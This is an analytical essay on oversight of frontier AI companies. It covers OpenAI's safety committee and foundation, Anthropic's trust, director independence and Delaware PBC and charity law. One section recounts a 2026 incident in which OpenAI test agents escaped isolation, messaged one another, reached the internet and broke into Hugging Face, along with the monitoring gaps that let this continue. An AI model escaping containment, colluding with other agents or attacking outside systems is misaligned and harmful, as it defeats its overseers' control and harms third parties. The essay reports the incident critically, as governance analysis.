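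The documents differ on how the committee's power works. Under the April 2025 framework, leadership decides and the committee "provides oversight." The agreement with California gives the committee "an effective approval right" consistent with its practice before the restructuring, but does not describe that practice. Outsiders can't read the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. It is therefore unclear whether every release has to wait for the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee objects. In the first case executives must persuade the committee that a model is safe, while in the second the committee must spot the problem in time.

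### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL. The trust appointed Narasimhan and probably Liddell. The committee could therefore help the trust's directors learn about a risky model before the full board discusses it. Neither man has made a career in AI safety, but Narasimhan knows what it is like to be subject to a release decision, because his drug company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has reviewed the evidence.

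KSL names the committee's members but mentions no power to stop a release, so it does not settle who has the final say, which Stokel-Walker found unclear in the prospectus. If the committee can only advise, its two members would need two more votes on a full board of seven to stop a release that executives wanted, and the chief executive would have to wait while they sought those votes.

### Two formal requests for delay

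Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the SSC, testified on May 12, 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said that twice "we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He said the committee had also caused delays by asking for more information or data before its final review, which it had done often. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

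This is the best public evidence that any overseer of a frontier AI developer has delayed a model's release. It also suggests that OpenAI waits for the committee's review, at least for some models, since a request for more data would delay a release only if OpenAI were waiting for that review.

However, *Not For Private Gain* points out that the public does not know when or why the committee used its powers, so outsiders cannot tell how long a delay lasted or whether it led OpenAI to change anything. If Kolter was counting from September 2024, the committee made two formal requests in about 20 months. That might be because OpenAI was careful, because the committee was undemanding, or because they settled problems informally.

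The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. Executives may not argue because they respect the committee's authority, which is the effect a credible veto should have. Or the committee may have asked only for delays that mattered little to the company. A long delay to a valuable model that a rival was about to match would be a harder test, and Kolter's testimony does not show whether the committee has ever asked for one.

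### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for answers to the test. About 1,200 agents communicated with one another, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain.

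OpenAI gave its own account on August 26 in a blog post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and in a longer technical report. Together they show when its staff could have stopped the agents:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left the first note asking other agents for help | No known response |
| Late May | Reached the internet | An internal team saw messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
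| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to an internal system | Responders traced an alert to the test, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the system until it failed | Responders found the break-in and took the system offline |
| July 7 | | The company resumed the tests |
| July 8–13 | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI connected the attack to its agents |
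| July 16 | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| July 19–20 | Gained control of some of OpenAI's research computers | An alert led staff to the agents, and they made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |
| July 21 | | OpenAI told the public |

About eight weeks passed between the internal team's first observations and the day OpenAI understood what its agents had done. The decision to resume testing on July 7 is the hardest to defend, because responders had just found that someone or something had taken over an internal system. In its technical report, OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time. It concludes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," while the blog post says they should have.

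OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI says the version it had by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

A veto over releases would not have prevented any of this. The agents mostly used an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so nobody would have asked the committee to approve it. The committee's written authority also covers safety practices during development, so it could probably have objected to resuming the tests if it had known about them.

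### What the committee is known to have heard

Nothing public shows that anyone told the SSC about the agents before July 21. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had taken part in the earlier decisions or known about previous failures to contain models. Three days after the disclosure, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee," according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI's August blog post did not mention the committee. By September 10, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI had not answered questions about his position, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026).

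The committee may have done a lot in private. But OpenAI's timeline suggests that even honest executives could not have warned it in time. If they had reported the July 5 break-in that week, they would probably have described a security flaw that engineers had found and were fixing. In 2023 the directors complained that Altman withheld information from them, whereas here the company's own leaders had not put the facts together.

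In a hypothetical example, a serious warning has to pass from a research team to security leaders, then to executives, then to the committee, and each step succeeds 80% of the time. The committee would hear about only 51% of serious warnings (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), even if nobody hid anything. If it also had its own source that independently caught half of all serious warnings, it would hear about 76%. A source that relied on the same executives or monitoring software would help less, because it would tend to miss the same things.

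### The pauses and the new rules

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for success, on the newest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

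The company also changed how staff must respond to a warning. Its monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In June, staff had traced an alert to a test but kept the test running. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power OpenAI needs, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

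Problems continued after the first pause. On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a new process for reporting incidents internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

While that pause was in force, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this standard a goal because each new level of capability can bring unpredicted behaviour.

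OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets broader rules for research, use by OpenAI's staff and release to the public. A model now needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. Training takes place offline, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). When someone orders a halt, the system must stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. No committee of part-time directors could react that fast, so the committee's job is to make sure that the people and software able to do so have clear instructions.

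The pauses were probably a much greater burden on OpenAI than any delay Kolter described. In its August blog post, OpenAI says the work had a significant cost and delayed its research, and it describes the pause as its own decision. Nothing public shows that the SSC ordered or requested either pause. Executives may have acted partly because they knew the committee could force them to. But they had plenty of other reasons after the public failure, so the pauses are better evidence that OpenAI can restrain itself after a scandal than that its overseers can restrain it beforehand.

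### Releasing Astra

Astra was a more direct test of the committee's power, because OpenAI did intend to sell it. OpenAI designated Astra as having critical cyber capabilities on September 1 and released it within about a week. 凤凰网 reports that the committee has the final say on releases, including this one. The public does not know what the committee asked to see or whether it required any changes.

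The framework gave the committee little guidance because it does not specify safeguards for models at the Critical level. OpenAI had left them out on the promise that it would add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not done so when it designated Astra as Critical. OpenAI had announced new protections, including isolated test environments and tighter security for the model itself, but the critics say it was improvising them as they became necessary.

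The release was not necessarily reckless, since new protections designed for a particular model may work better than rules written 17 months earlier. But the committee had to judge the protections without a standard that OpenAI had committed to in advance, when the company had spent heavily on the model and was ready to release it. Members who thought the protections inadequate would have had to explain what adequate ones looked like, which is difficult without technical staff of their own.

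### A part-time committee and its sources

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation's announced hires worked on grants and general operations. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the critics doubt they can properly oversee a company with so many serious incidents.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, came closest to defending this arrangement when he testified in May. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said it was "not a research organization" and that the company does the research and "ensures safety." He has a point about research, since a second laboratory inside the Foundation would be expensive and duplicate the company's work. But someone has to check the company's conclusions, and a few experts who worked only for the committee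 could read test results, ask for missing ones and follow up on incidents.

The committee has stronger rights to information than its small size suggests. Its chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives whatever the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. These rights guarantee that he knows as much as the directors do, but a warning that never reaches them won't reach him either. The Foundation's right to consult OpenAI's staff and models is useful only if its members know what to ask for. In June, they would have had to think to ask about messages between agents in a cybersecurity test.

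It is also unclear whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to state in its annual report whether the board does, and to disclose how much money, staff and access to its technology it gives the committee. The committee would need independent legal advice most if executives disputed its right to stop a release, because the company's lawyers would then be working for the other side.

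Paul Christiano's appointment in September gave the committee an expert on the risk that people lose control of AI systems. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these were only rough statements of his beliefs. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He said he was encouraged that the committee's other members and OpenAI's leaders took the issue seriously, but he also said outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." By that standard, his appointment proves little until the public can see what the committee does.

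Safety staff could be another source of information. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the SSC and two other bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. Balesni had worked on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and they say he did so in discussion with board members. This is only their side of a dispute, and they have an interest in how others see it. Still, if they are right that former colleagues are afraid to speak up, the committee has lost some of the people most likely to tell it something executives had missed or left out.

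### When a veto works without independent information

A committee that depends on management can still use a veto well if the company has to wait for its approval. A delayed release costs OpenAI money, so executives who want to launch a model have a reason to answer the committee's questions quickly. The members can withhold approval until they have enough evidence that the model is safe, without having to prove that it is dangerous. Kolter's account of delays while the committee waited for more data fits this pattern. The veto works less well if executives choose tests that make the model look safe, because a part-time director may not notice which tests are missing.

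The veto is much weaker against risks from training, internal tests and use by staff. This work often continues without anyone asking the committee for permission, so the members cannot stop it by withholding approval. They have to discover the problem and step in. Between May and July 2026 they would have had to do that without help from executives, who did not understand the problem.

OpenAI's new reviews could reduce this weakness by making staff stop and seek approval before a model moves to its next stage. They would do more for independent oversight if the SSC itself had to approve the riskiest steps, including restarting work after a serious incident. The SSC would also need to receive incident reports directly from the staff who write them, and have its own person to read them.

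## How overseers are kept independent of the money

Barring overseers from owning stock in the company is the simplest way to make them independent, but it needs other rules alongside it. An expert who worked only for OpenAI's safety committee would be a poor check on the company if OpenAI paid them in shares. But even a trustee with no shares may still hope for a job at the company, rely on it for information or be friends with its chief executive.

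### No shares, and pay that does not change

Even a tiny stake in a frontier AI developer is worth a lot of money. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.4 trillion at its offer price, so a trustee with 0.001% of the stock would have owned about $14 million worth. If delaying a model lowered the share price by 10%, that trustee would lose about $1.4 million, while a trustee on a fixed fee would lose nothing.

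When it announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment to the LTBT, Anthropic (2026) said that new trustees "have no financial stake in Anthropic." Because the trust's terms are unpublished, outsiders can't check whether the ban on a stake covers a trustee's spouse, or shares in Amazon and Google, which together own 28% of Anthropic. Now that Anthropic is listed, trustees with ordinary pension savings may also come to own a little of it through index funds.

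Anthropic did not mention trustees' pay when it announced the trust in 2023. A fixed fee does not depend on the share price, but a trustee who relies on a large fee has a reason to avoid any dispute that could lead to losing the seat.

The published rule covers the trustees but not the directors they elect. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that companies often pay directors in shares to align their interests with stockholders'. If the trust's directors hold stock, they would lose money by voting to delay a model, even though the trustees who chose them would not.

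### Short terms and members who choose each other

Trustees serve one-year terms so that their peers re-evaluate them often, as Morley and colleagues explain. Because the other trustees only have to decline to re-elect someone, they can easily remove a trustee who has stopped paying attention or grown too close to management, and also one who causes trouble.

Long terms, by contrast, make overseers harder to replace. Governors of the US Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms so that no president can quickly replace them all. Anthropic's board will have staggered three-year terms once the founders' control ends. Most major American companies have switched to electing every director each year. KSL says this makes them more responsive to shareholders, which is less useful in an overseer meant to resist shareholders.

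Nine people have held the trust's five seats since 2023. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, one seat was empty and two of the four trustees had served less than five months. New trustees have fewer loyalties, but they know less about the company and have had less time to learn which executives to believe.

The trustees choose their own successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. When Richard Fontaine joined the trust, Anthropic published a statement in which he mentioned his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and with the trust's team.

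Consultation is reasonable, since few sensible people would take the job without meeting the executives. But it also gives the chief executive an early chance to object, and trustees who want a good working relationship may drop a candidate he dislikes. The unpublished trust agreement could contain further rules on selection, as loops notes.

Evidence from ordinary companies suggests that the timing of a director's appointment matters. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) measured co-option, the fraction of a board that had joined after the chief executive took office, at large American listed companies. As co-option rose, chief executives became less likely to lose their jobs over poor performance. Their pay also rose without becoming more closely tied to performance, and their companies invested more.

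A stricter measure of board independence counts only the directors who are independent in the usual sense and joined before the chief executive took office. In one study, it was a better predictor of how well boards monitored management than the usual measure. Suppose a board has ten directors. Nine are independent by the usual definition, but six of those nine joined under the current chief executive. The board is 90% independent on the usual measure and 30% on the stricter one.

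Successful chief executives tend to stay longer and outlast the directors who were there first, so it is hard to be sure that gratitude explains the weaker monitoring. The study's measure also works badly at Anthropic. It uses the timing of a director's appointment as a stand-in for the chief executive's influence over it, but the trust's purpose is to reduce that influence. Dario Amodei has led the company from the start, so every other director counts as co-opted, including those the trust chose without needing his approval.

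The finding is more worrying for OpenAI, where almost every current director joined as part of the deal that brought Altman back in 2023, or later. Still, directors who join under a chief executive don't always side with him. Helen Toner joined the old board while Altman was chief executive, and she voted to dismiss him.

### Directors whose companies are customers

Many boards also limit directors' business ties to the company. In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. According to Not For Private Gain, both banks are important enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website.

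It is hard to predict how this would affect their votes. A customer may want a better model quickly, but a bank also has a lot to lose from a model that is good at hacking. More generally, people whose own companies rely on OpenAI's products may be reluctant to challenge its executives.

The agreements with the attorneys general require a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but they let the board decide whether an outside relationship compromises a director's independence. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so by a narrow definition OpenAI easily complies. Not For Private Gain argues that most of the directors have ties that could affect their judgement, such as running a major customer or holding interests in the AI sector. OpenAI has not published its conflict of interest policy or said which directors it considers independent. It also has not confirmed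 who sits on the audit, pay and nominations committees, which only independent directors may join.

A director with a conflict of interest can step aside from a vote. This works well for a single contract with the director's own company. But a new model may affect every customer, and directors who stepped aside each time would miss many of the most important decisions. A strict ban on such ties also has a drawback. Jay Kreps apparently left Anthropic's board over a conflict of interest, and the trust then lacked its majority for at least five months.

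### Two boards with mostly the same people

When OpenAI restructured, every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The Foundation's main power is to dismiss the company's directors, so using it would mostly mean people dismissing themselves or their colleagues. On business matters, directors who sit on both boards must also consider investors' returns when acting for the company and put the charity's mission first when acting for the Foundation.

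One advantage of the overlap is that directors who sit on both boards hear about the company's problems directly, while a wholly separate board would depend more on executives to brief it.

OpenAI had promised the attorneys general that a second director would sit only on the Foundation's board. In September it chose Paul Christiano, who will attend meetings of OpenAI Group's board as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

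The agreements keep Kolter off the company's board but give him full rights to observe its meetings. This meets the promise that he would serve only on the Foundation's board, although one could object that attending the company's meetings goes beyond that. Observing is a sensible compromise, because an observer can hear what the company's directors hear without having to vote in investors' interest.

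The promise was modest, though. OpenAI added three people to the Foundation's board in the summer and autumn of 2026, and two of them also joined the company's board. Kolter and Christiano remain a small minority of the Foundation's directors. They may have more influence on the safety committee, but the committee's other members all sit on both boards, and Kolter and Christiano can't outvote them if there are two or more.

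Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. When the Foundation announced his appointment, it did not say whether he had kept any financial interest from that time. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates frontier models. The Foundation says he will recuse himself there from everything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This addresses the most obvious conflict, but it also prevents the government from using one of its best-qualified people to evaluate any company's models.

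### Whose staff and whose lawyers

Overseers with no financial interest can still depend on people who have one. OpenAI Group must provide staff and resources to the Foundation free of charge, under a contract that OpenAI has not published. Employees lent by the company will usually return to it, so they may hesitate to write a report that embarrasses a future manager.

The Foundation has hired some staff of its own for grant-making. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's co-founders, leads the Foundation's work on helping society withstand risks from AI. He knows far more about the technology than most charity staff, but few people have closer ties to the company.

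Anthropic's trustees have a broad right to request information and resources that they reasonably need for the trust's purpose. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can refuse a request to protect customers' confidential information, or if the burden would clearly far outweigh the benefit. The first exception might let Anthropic withhold information from a test showing how a customer misused a model. How much these exceptions limit the trustees depends largely on who settles disagreements. At OpenAI, the Foundation's board makes the final decision about what is reasonable, while the published description of Anthropic's agreement does not specify who decides.

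Lawyers matter most in a dispute over what an overseer is allowed to do. Morley, Berger and Simmerman designed the trust while serving as Anthropic's outside counsel. Berger and Simmerman were partners at Wilson Sonsini, which is also named on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus. A company can properly hire lawyers to design its own structure, but if the trustees and the founders disagreed about what the agreement meant, the lawyers who knew it best would have been working for the company. The trustees could ask Anthropic to pay for a different firm, preferably one chosen before the dispute began.

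### An endowment made of the company's shares

No director of the OpenAI Foundation may personally receive any of its roughly $200 billion stake, but the Foundation still has a large financial interest in the share price. If delaying a model lowered the price by 10%, the Foundation would lose $20 billion on paper, equal to 20 years of grants at the $1 billion it planned for its first year.

Good intentions may make this conflict worse. In the earlier example, a release earns $20 billion and does an expected $50 billion of damage, for a net loss of $30 billion. Suppose the Foundation received 26% of the profit, or $5.2 billion, and spent it all on grants. If its directors believed that a dollar of grants did k times as much good as a dollar in an investor's pocket, they would favour the release when

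14.8 + 5.2 × k > 50,

which happens when k is more than about 6.8. A director who thinks the Foundation's medical grants save many lives could easily believe that. So a generous person running a charity could approve a release that an overseer with no endowment would refuse.

An argument for the OpenAI Foundation's endowment of company shares is that OpenAI's executives cannot take it back. A body that depended on OpenAI for a yearly budget would have to worry that the company might stop paying. Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, credits the restructuring with giving the Foundation access to "significant resources." The stake also gives directors some reason to care about the useful products that too much caution would delay, and a disaster that ruined OpenAI would also ruin the endowment.

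OpenAI Group's directors must also ignore the financial interests of stockholders, including the Foundation, when they decide safety issues. On paper, this stops them from approving a dangerous model to fund the Foundation's grants. However, the rule covers them only as directors of the company. When the same people meet as the Foundation's directors, their duty is to its mission, and they could argue that grants serve it.

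The Foundation's directors may well be disinterested, but the Foundation itself has a financial interest in OpenAI. Its oversight job conflicts with its grantmaking job, because restraining OpenAI can reduce the money it has to give away. At the 2026 trial, Bret Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization", which suggests that its leaders think more about grants than oversight. Not For Private Gain describes oversight as the more important job and the more neglected one.

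The Foundation could reduce the conflict by selling shares and buying other assets. If it sold half its stake, a 10% fall in the price would cost it $10 billion instead of $20 billion, and it would still appoint the whole board through its separate Class N stock. But shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell in such quantities, so this plan would give the Foundation a reason to want an early stock market listing.

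A company can also use its charity's wealth for its own purposes. In June 2026, the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. The group Not For Private Gain reports that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft seem to have paid for their participation from their businesses, and it worries that the Foundation is spending money that OpenAI would otherwise have spent itself.

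The sums could get much larger. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5% equity stake, without saying whose shares it would use. If all of OpenAI's 5% came from the Foundation, the Foundation would lose nearly a fifth of its stake, or about $38 billion, and other investors would lose nothing. If every stockholder gave up the same proportion, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion. Directors who sit on both the Foundation's and the company's boards would have to decide whose shares to give up.

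### Friendship, shared beliefs and future jobs

Rules about money don't prevent loyalties based on friendship. Ilya Sutskever waited to move against Altman until most of OpenAI's board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman, which suggests he thought friendship would influence the directors more than their lack of equity would.

Shared beliefs may be harder to guard against, because the people who hold them do not see a conflict. Anthropic's founders believe that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. A trustee who agrees could approve almost any risky release on the grounds that falling behind would be worse. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, describes "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley where people really think their work is good for humanity.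 When the trustee Zachary Robinson left in January, he said he was grateful that Anthropic remained "in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission." He may have been right, but a trustee who thinks so highly of executives will need strong evidence before overruling them.

Career hopes are easier to regulate. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026) reports that Cuéllar had been a trustee for a little over six months when Anthropic gave him an executive job on August 4. He had planned to move to Stanford University that summer, so he probably did not join the trust in the hope of a job at Anthropic. But later trustees know that such a move is possible. A rule barring trustees from working for the company for two years after they leave the trust would remove most of the temptation. If the trust has such a rule, it did not prevent Cuéllar's move.

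Christiano's appointment started an argument about a less tangible influence. On the LessWrong forum, a commenter on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* wrote that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, "to behave in low-integrity ways." The commenter expected Christiano to stop speaking frankly about the company. In the statement, Christiano had criticised how the whole industry, including OpenAI, was handling the risk, but said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. A better test of his frankness will be whether he criticises a specific decision he took part in.

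### What independence costs

The easiest way to find overseers with no ties to AI companies is to choose people who have never worked in AI. The LTBT has moved in that direction. There is little reason to suspect its newest members, a former central banker and an astrophysicist, of wanting to please the industry. But none of the trustees specializes in AI safety, so they will find it harder to judge whether Anthropic's procedures were good than to ask whether the company followed them.

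Christiano's career shows how few real experts there are. He has worked for OpenAI, served as one of Anthropic's first trustees and evaluated models for the government. A strict rule against past ties would have excluded him from the safety committee, along with many of the people best able to notice a missing test.

Overseers also need a reason to act. Someone with no shares, no friends at the company and no strong views about AI has little to gain from a public fight with its executives. Christiano thinks superintelligent AI built without much better alignment could kill most people, and he lists slowing development among the things companies can do about it. That conviction is a bias, and investors might reasonably fear that he would delay useful models too readily. But a large committee can tolerate one such member, since he cannot stop a release without persuading others.

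An overseer could also get independence and expertise from different people. Members with no ties to the industry could keep the votes, hire experts who had worked in it, and replace any who seemed too close to the company. This would suit the Foundation, which can easily afford to pay such experts itself, so they would not have to rely on OpenAI for their salaries or next jobs.

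## Legal duties and who can enforce them

Independent overseers with good advisers may still neglect their job, and so may the directors they choose. Someone must then be able to sue them, which requires standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. The people a dangerous model could hurt mostly don't have standing.

| | Public benefit corporation | Nonprofit | Purpose trust |
|---|---|---|---|
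| Example | Anthropic, OpenAI Group | OpenAI Foundation | LTBT |
| Duty | Directors balance profit, the people affected and a stated public benefit | Directors serve the charitable purpose | Trustees serve the trust's purpose |
| Who can sue over it | Stockholders with enough shares | The attorney general, insiders and some donors | Mainly those whom the trust's documents name |
| What a court can order | Block or undo a decision, but damages from directors are unlikely | Block a deal, recover assets or remove directors | Correct or replace the trustees |

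### What a PBC's directors owe, and to whom

Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance profit, the interests of the people affected and the public benefit, but does not specify how much weight to give each. It also provides that directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Directors must consider the public, but they owe that duty only to the company and its stockholders. If a public benefit corporation poisoned a town, the residents could not sue its directors for balancing these interests badly, but a large stockholder could, even one the poisoning did not affect.

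That stockholder would probably lose. A court treats directors as having met their duties if their decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Owning shares is not by itself a conflict of interest, so a founder with $20 billion of stock could still be disinterested in a vote on a profitable release. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict who fail to balance the competing interests have not acted disloyally or in bad faith. They would often owe no damages, because Delaware companies commonly excuse their directors from paying damages for mere carelessness.

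Section 367 limits who can bring the case. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offer price, 2% of the company was worth about $28 billion, while $2 million bought about 24,100 shares. Listing therefore made Anthropic's duty to the public far easier to enforce, at least in principle. OpenAI Group is unlisted, so its stockholders would need about $17 billion of stock to sue, based on the $852 billion valuation given in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

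The threshold depends on how many shares an investor holds, regardless of voting power, so Amazon and Google could sue Anthropic's directors even though their shares carry almost no votes. The LTBT probably could not sue, because it holds a single share with no claim on profits, and would have to replace the directors instead. The OpenAI Foundation easily qualifies with its 26% stake, but most of its directors are also directors of the company it would be suing.

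Stockholders also need evidence. A PBC must report to them at least every two years on how it has served the public, but it has to publish the report only if its charter or bylaws require it. Delaware last amended sections 365 and 367 in 2020. Its latest corporation law changes affect three other sections, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

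### The first Delaware ruling

The public benefit corporation (PBC) form dates from 2013, but no Delaware court ruled on the fiduciary duties of PBC directors until July 29, 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) explains the case. Simmerman is one of the lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust.

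The company, MPower Financing, lends to students. In early 2025 it was about to fall below the cash balance that its lenders required. Two of those lenders offered roughly $28 million on terms that would let them raise their share of its stock from about a quarter to nearly 85%. A committee of three directors hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for better offers and accepted the deal. Other stockholders sued the committee for not getting a better price.

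The court dismissed the case. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price for stockholders, but the court held that this rule conflicts with a PBC's duty to balance. It left open whether judges should still examine such sales more strictly than everyday decisions. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) explains that the stockholders lost because they could not overcome the protection in section 365. They conceded that the committee was disinterested and complained only that its members knew too little about the price, but they needed to challenge how well the members had informed themselves about all three interests. The court also read the sound-judgment test so narrowly that a company fails it only by getting essentially nothing in return, and MPower got money it urgently needed.

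The ruling helps a board that wants to put its mission first. Anthropic's directors could turn down a rich buyer with a poor safety record without automatically breaching a duty to stockholders. But the same protection covers directors who neglect the public to make money, because a model that earns billions has value to the company. It can also shield an investor who pressed the directors to make that choice. The claim that MPower's lenders had helped the directors breach their duty failed because there was no breach.

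One part of the reasoning could help a stockholder who cares about safety. If directors have to inform themselves about all three interests, a board that studied a model's likely revenue but never asked whom the model might hurt could lose the protection. But the board could keep the protection by reading a safety report before voting, even if it then ignored the warnings.

### How easily the status can end

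A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation (PBC). When Elon Musk sought an injunction against OpenAI, his lawyers said he had started xAI as a PBC in 2023 to further his commitment to open AI, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). xAI reportedly dropped the status in 2024 without announcing it. It was a Nevada company, so Delaware's rules did not apply, but Delaware has also made it easier to drop the status. Section 363 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) required special votes for some changes and gave certain stockholders who objected the right to have a court value their shares, but the current section contains neither provision.

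A Delaware public benefit corporation can now generally give up that status through an ordinary charter amendment, which the board proposes and holders of a majority of the votes approve. The public has no vote, and the stockholders, who alone can enforce the duty to the public, can help abolish it.

Whether the status lasts depends on who controls the board. At Anthropic, the directors elected by the trust could refuse to propose dropping it if they stayed united. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission. xAI had no comparable outside body that could stop Musk.

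### Charities and the attorney general

The directors of a charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and the attorney general can sue if they don't. According to Piedmont Exedra, most states give their attorney general authority over charities formed or operating in the state, which is why two attorneys general oversee OpenAI's nonprofit.

Courts let few people other than the attorney general sue to enforce a charity's duties. A charity can have a vast number of beneficiaries, and it might spend its money on lawyers if each of them could sue. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's supreme court then allowed suits by trustees and others with a special interest in the trust, partly because relying on one official had practical problems. Ordinary members of the public still have no standing.

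A donor who gives money without conditions generally cannot control how a charity uses it. But in 2005 a California court allowed a donor to sue over a gift to endow a professorship at a medical school. The donor had specified what the professor should do and where the money would go if the school did not comply.

Attorneys general have good reason to settle disputes with charities. A small office that oversees thousands of charities can take few cases to trial, and a case against a company as rich as OpenAI could occupy its lawyers for years and still fail. In a settlement, the office can get promises immediately, including some that a judge might never have ordered, as California and Delaware did when OpenAI restructured in 2025. But no court then decides what the charity was originally obliged to do, and outsiders have little say in the terms. Musk tried to get California's attorney general,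 Rob Bonta, to join his lawsuit as a plaintiff. When Bonta did not respond, Musk named him as a defendant.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). In September 2017 he told his co-founders he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman also reassured Musk, but in November he wrote privately that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." Musk left the board in February 2018. A year later, OpenAI created its for-profit partnership and moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into it.

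Musk sued in federal court in August 2024. By November he and his fellow plaintiffs had 26 claims against OpenAI, its leaders, Microsoft and others. The central claim was that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which OpenAI breached by becoming a closed, profit-making business. Other claims included fraud, unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that fairly belongs to someone else) and breaches of competition law.

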